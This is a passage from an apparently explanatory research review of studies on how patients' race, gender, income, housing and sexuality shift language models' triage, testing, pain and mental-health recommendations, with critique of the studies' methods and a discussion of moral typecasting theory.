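| Urgent or non-urgent | More urgent for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients | Expected danger if the patient waits |
| Further tests, from none to a scan | More for high-income patients, fewer for low-income patients | Ability to pay |
| Treatment, from outpatient care to intensive care | More intensive for Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, homeless and transgender patients; less for middle-income patients and students | Whether the patient can recover safely at home |
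| Mental health assessment | More for gay, bisexual, transgender and homeless patients | Rates of depression in the group |

Models order more scans for rich patients, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they rated rich people as suffering less. But a scan helps find the cause of pain and doesn't relieve it, so the gap may reflect only rich patients' presumed ability to pay. Similarly, it can make sense to admit a homeless patient with symptoms for which a doctor would send a housed patient home to rest.

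The significant increases in urgent triage were also smaller (under two percentage points) than those in mental health assessment (about 2.5 to 32 points). Some of the increases in mental health assessment had little to do with disadvantage. In one case, a 45-year-old has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models changed their answer to recommend a mental health assessment whether the prompt called the patient gay or heterosexual. Mentioning anyone's sexuality in a note about back pain may suggest that it is relevant to the problem.

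GPT-4o often justified these recommendations on the grounds that marginalised patients are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors tend to overlook it. This resembles the assumptions of vulnerability that Womick and colleagues found in people. But the explanations are weak evidence of why the model made the recommendations, because Omar and colleagues asked for the explanations afterwards. When they questioned 40 such recommendations, GPT-4o withdrew 24 of them.

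Other triage studies have less consistent results. Young and Matthews describe one that compared models' decisions with the patients' later outcomes. Homelessness changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race and insurance did not. In Young and Matthews' own earlier study, changing a patient's gender changed the triage decision 9.9% to 43.8% of the time in five commercial models. Some of those changes were probably noise, since another team found that repeating an identical prompt changed a clinical model's action in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs.

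### Identity cues in the user's writing

Patients don't usually start by telling a chatbot their race. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a model's advice changes with what a user has written earlier. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and ended each with a medical question, such as whether someone who has had a headache for two days should go to the doctor. Llama 3 and Qwen3 had to answer yes or no, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers.

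Both models tended to recommend medical care more often to non-White users than to White users with the same symptoms, although they recommended it less often to users of mixed ethnicity. They also recommended it less often to older users, and Qwen3 did so for non-binary users too. A medical doctor had checked that the right answer to each question shouldn't depend on who was asking.

Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on almost half of the 102 questions, but the average shifts by ethnicity and gender appear to have been at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers had also chosen the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect.

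Some users may have stated their identity, and different groups may have discussed different subjects, so the users' writing style may not be the cause. Nearly all the Black users were from Africa, so the models could have been responding to region rather than race.

Perceived vulnerability doesn't easily explain the results for older users, since people usually see the old as frail. A model might treat an older person's headache as less painful, or it might treat older people as already seeing a doctor regularly. The yes-or-no answers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

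### Whether the pain estimates fit typecasting

Young and Matthews' study did not find that models rated men's pain lower than women's, a difference we would expect if models treated men as agents and therefore as less sensitive to pain. The data also don't support the idea that models have learned the human belief that Black people feel less pain. When the prompt stated race, the average gap between Black and White patients favoured Black patients in 15 of 17 model configurations, but the median gap was only 0.03 points.

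The evidence on wealth is much weaker. Omar and colleagues' pain scores may just repeat what the patients reported, and their other measures conflict. Wealthier patients got more scans, while homeless patients got more opioids and more urgent care. Neither the idea that the rich suffer less nor the idea that the poor are tougher explains all of these results.

None of these studies tests typecasting in its strict form, because they examine patients' race, sex and income rather than their moral records. Adding a moral record to Young and Matthews' 50 cases would make them such a test.

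It is also unclear why the gender gap in the retold quarrels doesn't appear in the medical cases. In a quarrel, a model has to infer how upset the other person was, while a medical case may describe someone grimacing and unable to sit still, so the model may rely less on stereotypes. Developers may also have worked harder to remove bias from medical answers.

Another difference is that nobody is to blame for a kidney stone. In Schein and Gray's theory, blaming a wrongdoer raises the perceived harm to the victim, so a model might see more harm to women only when somebody is at fault. This can't fully explain typecasting, which Gray and Wegner also reported for spilled coffee and scraped hands. A simple test would be to have models rate the pain of the same broken arm in a man and a woman, once after a fall on the stairs and once after a push.
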